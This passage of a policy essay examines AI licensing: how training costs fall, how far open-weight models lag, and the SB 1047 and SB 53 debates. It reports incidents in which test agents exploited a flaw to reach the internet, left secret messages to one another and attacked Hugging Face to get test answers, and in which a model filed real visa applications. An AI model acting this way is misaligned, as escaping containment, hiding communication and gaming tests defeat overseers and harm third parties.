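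In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify where the savings came from. They trained small models with and without particular inventions, measured how much compute each invention saved, and extrapolated to larger models. They could account for savings of about 2.1-fold a year over the same period, somewhat less than Ho and colleagues had found.

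Estimates for more recent years are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it tracked the least compute any model had used so far to reach that level. That amount fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. Anson Ho, who worked on the 8-month estimate, wrote a review of the evidence for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess for all stages of training was 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold.

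These estimates describe compute and don't account for changes in its price. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. The last two columns of the table combine that rate with each estimate.

| Estimate | Years covered | Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost halves every | Time for $100 million to become $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
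| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 7.2 months | 4.0 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 5.8 months | 3.2 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Recent | 10-fold | 3.1 months | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, lower figure | 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 2.6 months | 1.4 years |
| MIRI, higher figure | 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 1.8 months | 1.0 year |

All of these numbers are uncertain. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, and few tests stay useful long enough to compare an old model with a new one. Ho's review found published estimates with error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Drawing a line through the most efficient models can depend on a handful of points, and it has sometimes produced absurd results such as 30,000-fold. Companies may also train their models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Ho accepted that Parker Whitfill,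 a critic of the 8-month study, might be right that it overstated the rate of progress by a factor of up to nine.

Gundlach and colleagues give another reason to doubt that past rates will continue. Most of the savings they could explain came from the move to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and from a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Transformers were already standard when OpenAI trained GPT-4, so nobody can get that saving again. Both changes also saved more in large training runs than in small ones, and the researchers conclude that large developers have gained more from better algorithms than small ones have.

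However, the difference between large and small runs probably matters little for licensing. Gundlach and colleagues found the modest savings at around 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. They take about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP as typical for notable models in 2023, and Falcon's developers used more than that. A developer with a million dollars is small by industry standards but can still train at a scale where the savings are large.

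A newcomer also has to know the efficient methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Such secrecy could lengthen the waiting times in the table. Even so, every central estimate is four years or less, so "a few years" looks about right and may even overstate how long a license requirement would last.

### Why the largest developers stay ahead

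Pilz and colleagues accepted that training gets cheaper but drew a different conclusion from it. They distinguished an "access effect", in which more people can afford a given level of performance, from a "performance effect", in which everyone, including the richest developers, gets a better model for the same money.

In a hypothetical case, a large company, a medium-sized one and a hobbyist each have a fixed budget, and at first none can afford to train a model with some dangerous ability. As training gets cheaper, the large company reaches that ability first, then the medium-sized one, then the hobbyist. By then, the large company has moved on to abilities that neither of the others can reach. In practice, the leaders' advantage has been even greater because they have kept raising their budgets.

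A government that watches only the largest developers would therefore see most new dangers first. Pilz and colleagues concluded that such oversight could address the most severe risks "at least for a time." This is a good answer to the worry that licensing must eventually mean policing everyone. If the compute threshold rises with the frontier, it may never cover more than a few firms.

A rising threshold stops covering abilities that are still dangerous. *From AGI to ASI* puts the combined growth from better chips, more spending and better algorithms at about tenfold a year. At that rate, an ability that requires the largest training run today would require only a tenth of the largest run a year from now. If officials kept the threshold at a tenth of the largest run, a newly discovered ability would fall below it after about a year. A fixed threshold would cover the ability for longer, but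 it would also cover more and more developers.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, makes the same distinction between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed level of capability in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). A government can concentrate on the largest projects if it wants to know how close companies are to human-level AI, but to keep terrorists from getting help with smallpox, it has to control one level of capability permanently, even as the cost of reaching that level falls. Much of the 2023 case for licensing rested on dangers like this one.

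Pilz and colleagues recognized that being ahead does not always protect the leaders or anyone else. On some tasks, there is little room left to improve, so latecomers catch up. Computers, for example, have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s. Something similar may be true of weapons, because once a model can guide an attack, it hardly matters that another company has a more capable one. A better model can help defenders, for example by finding software flaws before criminals do, but a very capable biology model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design.

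### How GPT-4's abilities spread

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the first serious rivals took nine months to a year to appear. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, with better scores than GPT-4 on most of the tests it reported, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. At the end of 2024, the programmer Simon Willison counted 18 organizations with models ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Those votes measure how much people like an answer more than how capable the model is, but Epoch AI's data from May 2026 also shows at least eight other developers scoring above the original GPT-4 on an index that combines many tests: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Moonshot, xAI and Z.ai.

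At first, cheaper training contributed little to the spread of models as capable as GPT-4. Meta caught up because it had the money to train Llama 3.1, an open-weight model released in July 2024, with almost twice as much compute as GPT-4. The savings became obvious in December 2024 with DeepSeek-V3, a better model than the original GPT-4. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4.

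In its technical report, DeepSeek estimated the training cost at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers only the official training run, not salaries or earlier research and experiments, so it is far below what DeepSeek spent developing the model. It is a better guide to what an imitator would pay, because DeepSeek published its methods and the model's weights, and a company using them would not have to repeat every experiment.

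Comparing DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the $100 million reported for GPT-4 gives a rough check on the estimates. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about 28 months before DeepSeek-V3 came out. The cost fell 18-fold over that time, halving about every seven months. The true rate was probably faster, since DeepSeek-V3 was the better model, although the two figures may not include the same expenses. At seven months per halving, the cost of a model like GPT-4 would have fallen to $1 million by the summer of 2026, just under four years after OpenAI trained the original.

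Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the cost of catching up harder to measure. The new model gains many of the stronger model's abilities for much less compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models.

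A compute threshold works poorly against distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, because the compute used to train the stronger model isn't counted toward the new model's total. But the developer needs access to those answers, and a licensed company could be required to guard them by watching for customers who collect them in bulk. Distillation also fits the pattern that Pilz and colleagues described, in which leading developers reach a capability first and others follow at a fraction of the cost.

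The eight developers in Epoch AI's data are all large companies or well-funded startups, not hobbyists or criminal groups. After three years of falling costs, there were still few enough of them for an agency to police. However, four of the eight are Chinese, and an American license could not bind them. Several of the eight also publish their weights, so a small group that wants GPT-4's abilities no longer has to train a model. Kapoor and Narayanan were right that these abilities would spread within a few years, but large companies publishing their weights contributed more to the spread than small companies training models cheaply.

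### How far open-weight models trail

For someone who only wants to use a capable model, the relevant delay is how long it takes before anyone can download a model as good as the best closed one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay on 3 December by finding, for each open-weight model, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on an index of AI progress.

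| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, 2026) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, 2026) | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (2026) | 175 |

The gap grows each day until a better open model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind the frontier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Both gaps are measured from public releases, and companies may have had equally good models in private for some time before that.

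Other measurements mostly give longer delays. Epoch AI found an average delay of four months since January 2026, up from the three months it had reported the previous October. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

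The estimated delay for an individual model also depends on the tests used. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. By Raschka's measure, open models caught up with the closed frontier of that day two months later, with Llama 3.1. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, which averages four tests, finds that they took seven months to reach GPT-4o, with DeepSeek-V3 in December.

The best evidence on dangerous abilities is about hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated computer networks that they must break into without help. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and as well on the networks as closed models released about seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the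 institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.2's successor.

The models' own safeguards barely slowed the testers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few tasks but complied when the testers asked again. Cost was not much of an obstacle either. One long attempt to break into a network cost about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results do not show that the models could break into a well-protected company.

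An attacker who can download a model does not have to wait for training to become affordable. As long as some developer outside a licensing system keeps publishing strong models, licensing delays attackers for a time closer to the months in Raschka's table than to the years in the formula.

### What a delay is worth

Toner calls the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer." During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Hospitals and power companies could improve their computer security, and software makers could use the newest models to find and fix flaws. Governments could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. Toner offers these as examples and leaves the actual list to specialists.

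Toner accepts limited efforts to lengthen the buffer, such as keeping new frontier models private for a while. She objects to policies that try to stop an ability from ever spreading. She compares such a policy to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

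On this view, a license requirement could be worthwhile even if it lasted "a few years at most", so that limit is less damning than Kapoor and Narayanan made it sound. Pilz and colleagues had already written about a "critical period" for preparing defenses. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, including Heim and Anderljung, agreed that controlling who develops AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and urged governments to help society adapt as well. By 2024, then, leading supporters of regulating frontier AI had accepted much of the critics' point about falling training costs.

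A delay helps only if someone uses it to build a defense that can be finished before the delay ends. A software company can fix a known flaw within a few months, but replacing old equipment in thousands of hospitals or water plants takes years. Gaps remained in American DNA screening in 2026, and extra time from a license requirement would not have closed them unless the government had also required screening.

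Toner acknowledges that the idea has limits, since several new dangers could arrive at once, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much more dangerous. She also does not expect adaptation to help much against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with that problem. In early 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

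Narayanan and Kapoor are more doubtful that governments should try to buy time this way. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations adopt new tools much more slowly than inventors produce them. They count licenses to build or release powerful AI among non-proliferation policies, which they think make society brittle. If a government relies on keeping models scarce, one leak or one successful foreign developer can defeat the plan. They prefer resilience, meaning defenses that still work when dangerous models are common.

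The paper's point about brittleness is persuasive, and the open-weight models of 2026 support it. Slow adoption is less reassuring about misuse. A hospital takes years to adopt AI because it has to retrain staff, protect patients and satisfy regulators, but a small group of hackers has none of these obligations and can start using a new model the day it comes out. Defenders can be slowed by the same caution that slows AI's effect on the economy.

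*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay from Narayanan and Kapoor's publisher, the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses what stronger controls would involve. It notes that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those limits were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is physically scarce. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but training a model to a given level of ability takes fewer of them each year.

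Barnett, who works at MIRI, wants governments to be able to halt frontier development, and in *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes slowing the fall in training costs. How quickly the cost halves depends on how much research people do, so governments could restrict research that makes training more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues offer some support for this approach, because if the biggest savings appear only in very large training runs, limits on those runs would also slow the discovery of better methods. Barnett thinks some research restrictions would probably be necessary to hold back AI progress for more than a few months.

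Such restrictions would go far beyond the licenses that Altman or Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023. Barnett suggests that officials could enforce them by keeping track of AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, with other countries able to check that nobody is running a secret program. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to take part, and Barnett acknowledges that monitoring people would achieve much less once AI systems can do the research themselves.

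## Whether licensing draws attention from present harms, and what the critics wanted instead

Licensing's supporters mainly wanted to prevent rare, severe harms, such as biological attacks and the loss of human control over AI. Many critics in 2023 thought this was the wrong place to start. They argued that talk of catastrophe would leave people and lawmakers less concerned about discrimination, fraud and the mistreatment of workers. They also argued that a rule on building models would miss harm that arises when people use them.

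Either claim could be true without the other. Legislators who care a lot about discrimination can still pass a law that does nothing about it, and a law aimed at preventing catastrophe may not change how much people worry about fraud.

### The distraction claim in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Kapoor and Narayanan replied about a week later, arguing that the letter focused on speculative versions of real problems instead of the versions already hurting people. In response to its warning about machines flooding the world with propaganda, they raised the problem of people trusting chatbots' wrong answers. On whether AI should take over every job, they pointed to companies that profited from artists' work without paying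 for it. They thought the letter distracted people from these existing problems and made them harder to solve.

At the end of May, AI scientists and company leaders, including Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In response, Narayanan, Howard and the philosopher Seth Lazar accepted that extreme risks belonged in the discussion. But they argued that if runaway AI depended on a scientific advance nobody could predict, present harms should come first, and that a society that failed to deal with those had little reason to trust itself to handle later ones.

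In his July essay, Howard quoted the complaint that attention to extinction "takes the air out of more pressing issues", but set it aside. He then argued that licensing would fail even if the danger of extinction were real, so his case does not depend on that complaint.

For the claim to hold, worry about catastrophe must displace worry about present harms in particular, which does not follow from attention being limited. It might increase that worry instead. Someone who reads that AI could end the world may become more suspicious of AI in general, including programs that screen job applications.

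### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

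Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed people's ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. A negative number would support the distraction claim.

| Study | Participants | AI's capability to cause the harm | Likelihood (1–10 scale) | Impact (1–10 scale) |
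|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 (1–5 scale) | — | — |
| 2, May 2024 | 3,000, half in the US and half in the UK | — | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| 3, June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 (1–5 scale), +0.14 (1–10 scale) | +0.07 | +0.11 |

The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look meaningful by chance. After they corrected for this, only the increase in Study 1 was statistically significant. The one result that fits the distraction claim, the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, had an adjusted *p*-value of 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The fall did not reappear in Study 3, which had a larger sample and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one. But Study 3 had no British participants, so it could not rule out an effect in Britain.

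Headlines about existential risk did lead people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. Even so, people in every group in Study 3 considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming articles make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or misinformation. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of months of repeated coverage, and almost none about the effect on institutions. A person filling in a survey can rate every danger as serious, but a senator has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a limited budget, so time or money spent on one danger is unavailable for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, also notes that the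 experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Governments can evidently work on present harms and catastrophic risk at the same time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had a section on civil rights as well as reporting duties for large models. In September 2024, California legislators sent Governor Gavin Newsom a major bill on catastrophic risk, and in the same month he signed 17 bills on generative AI, covering matters such as deceptive election content and sexual deepfakes. But this record gives only a hint of an answer, because nobody knows whether governments would have done more about present harms if catastrophe had taken up less of the debate.

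### Howard's case for regulating use

Howard's argument about how laws work does not depend on whether licensing draws attention from present harms. He argued that a model is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another and does nothing by itself. It can cause harm only when someone connects it to something, such as a hospital's records or an email account. He concluded that developing a model cannot be a harmful activity, and that the law should govern what people do with models, especially in high-risk fields like medicine. The law treats blackmail this way, punishing the person who writes the note rather than the company that made the paper.

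Howard wanted governments to act before harm occurred in some cases. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks and an audit beforehand. He also wanted governments to secure the infrastructure itself. If it turned out that a criminal could make a dangerous pathogen with a benchtop DNA printer, securing every printer would be a big job, but he thought it would be smaller and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers.

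Howard's argument is strong for present harms. Many harmful systems are too small to meet any compute threshold. One of his later examples is Robodebt, a scheme in which the Australian government wrongly pursued welfare recipients for debts based on a simple automated calculation. Licensing GPT-4 would also not show whether a particular employer uses it fairly. Existing law often covers such cases. For example, a lender that discriminates by race breaks the law whatever software it uses.

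Supporters of licensing could accept all of this. Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules for frontier models in addition to rules for particular industries, and some writers who focus on how AI is used also want both. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models.

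The case for waiting to regulate a model until it is in use depends on whether people can still prevent or repair the harm at that point, so it is weaker for severe harms. A model hurts nobody until someone runs it, but laws often apply before anyone gets hurt, as when police stop a drunk driver before a crash.

### Theft, internal use and agents that act on their own

A thief who copies a model's weights has no reason to obey rules about using it, and Howard himself expected such thefts. A law that covered only applications would not require the developer to guard the weights, because storing a model is not using it. Lawmakers could require good security without creating a license, but they would then be regulating developers before release.

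*What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) deals better with models that a company uses internally. It distinguishes release, which means giving other people a model's weights and code, from deployment, which means running the model as part of a system. Private use counts as deployment, even during training, if the model's outputs affect outside systems. Howard sees no safety reason to treat private and public deployment differently, and wants the law to cover both.

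An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 showed why this matters. During an internal test of hacking ability, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, some left secret messages for one another. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers to get the answers to the test.

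This was a deployment by Howard's definition, so the law he wanted would apply to it, while a law covering only a list of high-risk applications, such as hiring or medicine, would not. But a law that governs how developers test unreleased models is very close to one that governs development, which makes the difference between Howard and his opponents much smaller.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, which weakens Howard's comparison with pens and paper, because a person has to decide to do harm with those. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a milder case at Anthropic. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the practice page failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website. In May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department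 processed.

A law that regulates use can still hold the company responsible, since the company gave the model access to the internet. But a court would have to decide what the company should have foreseen, which is hard when a model has unexpected abilities. The July paper gives such abilities as one of its main reasons for acting before release. Liability also works badly when the damage exceeds what the responsible party can pay, or when nobody can find that party.

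Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point to a case of this kind. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models running on local computers could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Licensing new frontier models would not help here either, because these models are already public.

Some researchers have proposed regulating the large companies that build frontier AI, instead of their models or how people use them. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compares this with the way the United States supervises banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly. Such a law could cover security and internal testing without defining when a model counts as new or deployed. It would miss a dangerous model from a small company and do little about a hospital or employer that uses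 a model badly.

### The same dispute over California's SB 1047

In 2024 Californians had much the same argument about Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, to have a way to shut the models down, and to undergo an outside audit every year. The bill would have placed duties on developers before release, but unlike a licensing law, it would not have required them to get the state's permission to release a model.

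Howard thought the bill should cover deployed systems instead of released models. A company can put safeguards into a system like ChatGPT, but anyone who downloads a model can change how it behaves. Howard's example was a version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 whose makers had removed much of the original's political censorship with about 0.03 percent of the original training time. If developers had to show that nobody could use a model to cause harm, they could never publish a powerful one.

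Wiener had said that open-source developers could comply, because they would only have to test for a few extremely hazardous abilities and take reasonable precautions. After publishing the essay, Howard learned from a legislative committee that the bill's original definition had been meant to cover systems after all.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his reasons, close to Howard's, was that the bill did not account for whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions.

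The bill's supporters returned to the argument after the attack on Hugging Face. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and others said that mandatory audits might have helped prevent it. Both claims are uncertain because the bill applied only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost above $100 million. If OpenAI's model was below the compute threshold, as McCandlish's comment suggests, SB 1047 would not have covered it either.

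### What the critics wanted instead

Most of the critics wanted some regulation. In June 2023 Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues at Stanford, including Bommasani, sent three proposals to the Commerce Department, which had asked for advice on holding AI developers accountable. They called for more disclosure by developers, evaluations of models' effects on society as well as their technical performance, and guardrails that would let open-source development continue responsibly.

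Narayanan and Kapoor developed the first idea into a proposal for transparency reports, similar to those that social media companies publish. AI companies would regularly report how people use their products and how often harm results. Only the companies could see, for example, how many people asked a chatbot for medical advice and how often it was wrong, so the public debate was based largely on anecdotes. Such reports would be useful whichever harms turned out to matter most.

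Guha and colleagues recommended adverse event reporting, which the FDA uses to learn about drugs' side effects after approval. People would report harmful AI behavior, from a wrong diagnosis to instructions for making a pathogen. An agency would pass each report to whichever regulator already had authority, or note that none did. Simple registration would help officials find other models that might have the same fault. The researchers thought this would take relatively little staff or technology.

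The critics also wanted outside auditors to check companies' claims. The government would oversee the auditors, so it would not have to audit AI systems itself. They based this on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges.

Guha and colleagues acknowledged that registration, disclosure and audits share many of licensing's problems. All three also need a definition of which models they cover, and a developer might evade a threshold by training several smaller models and combining their outputs. Audits, like licenses, need a standard to check against. An auditor who depends on the audited company for income may approve whatever the company does. The government also has few people who can interpret the results, since fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs took government jobs.

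They therefore prefer the lighter tools mainly because mistakes in designing them would do less harm. A badly designed license can stop useful work or give a dangerous model official approval, which is worse than the wasted time and missed incidents that a bad reporting system would cause. Reporting also gives officials the information they would need to write a better rule later. However, it cannot prevent the first disaster of a new kind, which is what Anderljung and colleagues wanted licensing to do.

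Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, proposed a more ambitious alternative to licensing in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). The FCC had overseen more than three million licenses to use the airwaves, and in his experience they came to protect the businesses that held them more than the public. Unlicensed broadcasters were also hard to stop. One pirate station that the FCC shut down was an ordinary laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he expected open-source models to make "pirate AI" just as easy.

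Wheeler called Altman's proposal "two-thirds of the right idea." He wanted to keep the standards and the new agency but drop the license. The standards would apply to every AI provider and limit a product's effects, leaving its design to the maker. His example was Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The FCC was concerned only with whether the signal interfered with other devices, not how the toy worked.

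The comparison supports Wheeler's case less than it appears to. Interference is a single, well-understood effect that engineers can measure in a laboratory, but nobody has an equally settled way to measure how much a model manipulates people or helps with a cyberattack. A standard that a product must meet before it goes on sale can also work much like a deployment license. The Stanford group also disagreed with Wheeler about the agency, preferring to strengthen the agencies that already had some authority over AI.

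### From the veto to the state laws

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Its authors also included Lindsey Gailmard and Inioluwa Deborah Raji from the Stanford group. California's Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, put part of this approach into law, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. Critics of licensing therefore directly influenced what American states did instead.

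California adopted the critics' tools only in part.

| What the critics proposed | What California's SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Reports on how people use models and what harm results | Published safety plans and information about new models, with a focus on catastrophic risk |
| Reporting of a wide range of harmful events | Reports of a short list of "critical safety incidents" |
| Outside audits under government oversight | No outside audits |
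| A larger role for existing agencies | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the attorney general enforces the law |

A developer must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to satisfy opponents. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large developers must also regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

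California's law defines catastrophic risk as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice would not meet that definition. The state applied the critics' preferred tools mainly to the kind of harm they thought already got too much attention.

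### How the state laws have worked

The incident at OpenAI, in which agents broke into another company's servers, was the first serious test of California's reporting rule, and the rule did not apply. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold." The law covers a model that escapes control if someone dies or is injured, and a model that deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. The break-in fit neither description, since it injured no one.

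OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, other incidents also came to light without a state report, through independent researchers, government testers, AI companies and the companies that agents had broken into. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to share the lessons with one another.

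This is a failure of California's definition more than of incident reporting itself. Winshell (2025) pointed out in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that New York's bill, as legislators first passed it, had a broader definition. It included cases in which a model acted without a user's request, if they showed an increased risk of serious harm. GovAI wants reporting rules to cover near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also suggests protecting companies that report early and candidly, since a developer that expects punishment has a reason to look less closely for problems. Anderljung worked at GovAI when he led the July 2023 paper, so supporters and critics of licensing now want much the same thing on incident reporting.

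A broader definition would produce many more reports, and state officials would have to decide which ones matter. Reports from developers will never be enough for open-weight models, because the developers cannot see what happens after a download. Matias and Zhang therefore call for independent incident reporting that covers open models and agents. California's law directs the Office of Emergency Services to take reports from the public, but a member of the public may not know which model was behind an attack.

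The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack also shows what audits can miss when a company sets their terms. OpenAI let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, and their detailed published account included warnings about future models, so the inquiry was more than a formality. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Overseen audits of the kind Guha and colleagues proposed could have covered those questions if the government had set the scope instead of OpenAI.

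Without audits, it is hard to tell whether developers keep the promises they publish. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The attorney general has since begun investigating the OpenAI attack.

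Supporters of the state laws describe them as a beginning. John Bailey, in a report for AEI, a think tank generally skeptical of regulation, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. In *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues defended California's law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. They also wrote that the state needs stronger outside evaluation and must make sure it hears about serious incidents. Cuéllar co-wrote it, as he did the Stanford article. He did the work at the Carnegie Endowment and has since joined Anthropic, which the law regulates.

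Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety tests before they allow its deployment. Governments could use the evidence that transparency laws produce for this purpose, which would move them back toward the kind of approval that Cuéllar and the Stanford critics had doubted a government could manage.

California has begun to go beyond transparency. In September 2026, the governor ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The next steps, which the state published on 18 November, include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI laboratories, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. If officials could order such a shutdown themselves, their power would be much like the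 power to revoke a license, which Altman asked Congress to create in May 2023.

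## Advantage to large companies, and the separate charge of bad faith

When Altman asked Congress in May 2023 for an agency that could grant and revoke licenses, OpenAI already had the most capable language model at the time. Later competitors would have needed the government's permission to catch up. Critics made several complaints about this, often without distinguishing them. One was that licenses would favor established companies, whatever anyone intended. Another was that the companies wanted licenses for that reason. Some critics went further and said the companies had invented or exaggerated the dangers of AI to get licensing adopted.

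Of the three complaints, only the one about competition bears on whether licensing would work. The other two are about the companies' honesty, and a law can shut out competitors even if everyone who supported it was sincere.

### How a license favors companies that already have one

Much of the cost of getting a license is the same for a large company and a small one, so the burden is heaviest for a newcomer that has found a cheap way to train. Testing whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, for example, takes the same experts and volunteers no matter who built the model. Suppose that tests, lawyers and paperwork cost $5 million per model. That would add 5 percent to the $100 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, but almost 90 percent to the $5.6 million that DeepSeek estimated for the official training run of DeepSeek-V3.

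Waiting for approval also costs a newcomer more. An established company can keep selling its last approved model while officials review the next one. A startup with nothing approved has to pay staff and rent chips without income from customers.

Howard pointed out that under a development license, a newcomer would need permission to build a model as good as those the leaders already had. He thought the licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world, because it would decide who could build what might be the most powerful technology in history. He expected people who wanted power to seek jobs in the government departments that made these decisions or at the companies that had the models.

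His deeper worry was the gap between a full model and the restricted service the public can use. People with the full model can retrain it, study how it works and use it to build the next one faster, so a leading company tends to extend its lead. Companies can create this gap without a licensing law, as Anthropic does by giving the public Fable and keeping Mythos for organizations that apply. Licensing could make the gap permanent if it also stopped others from publishing a comparable model.

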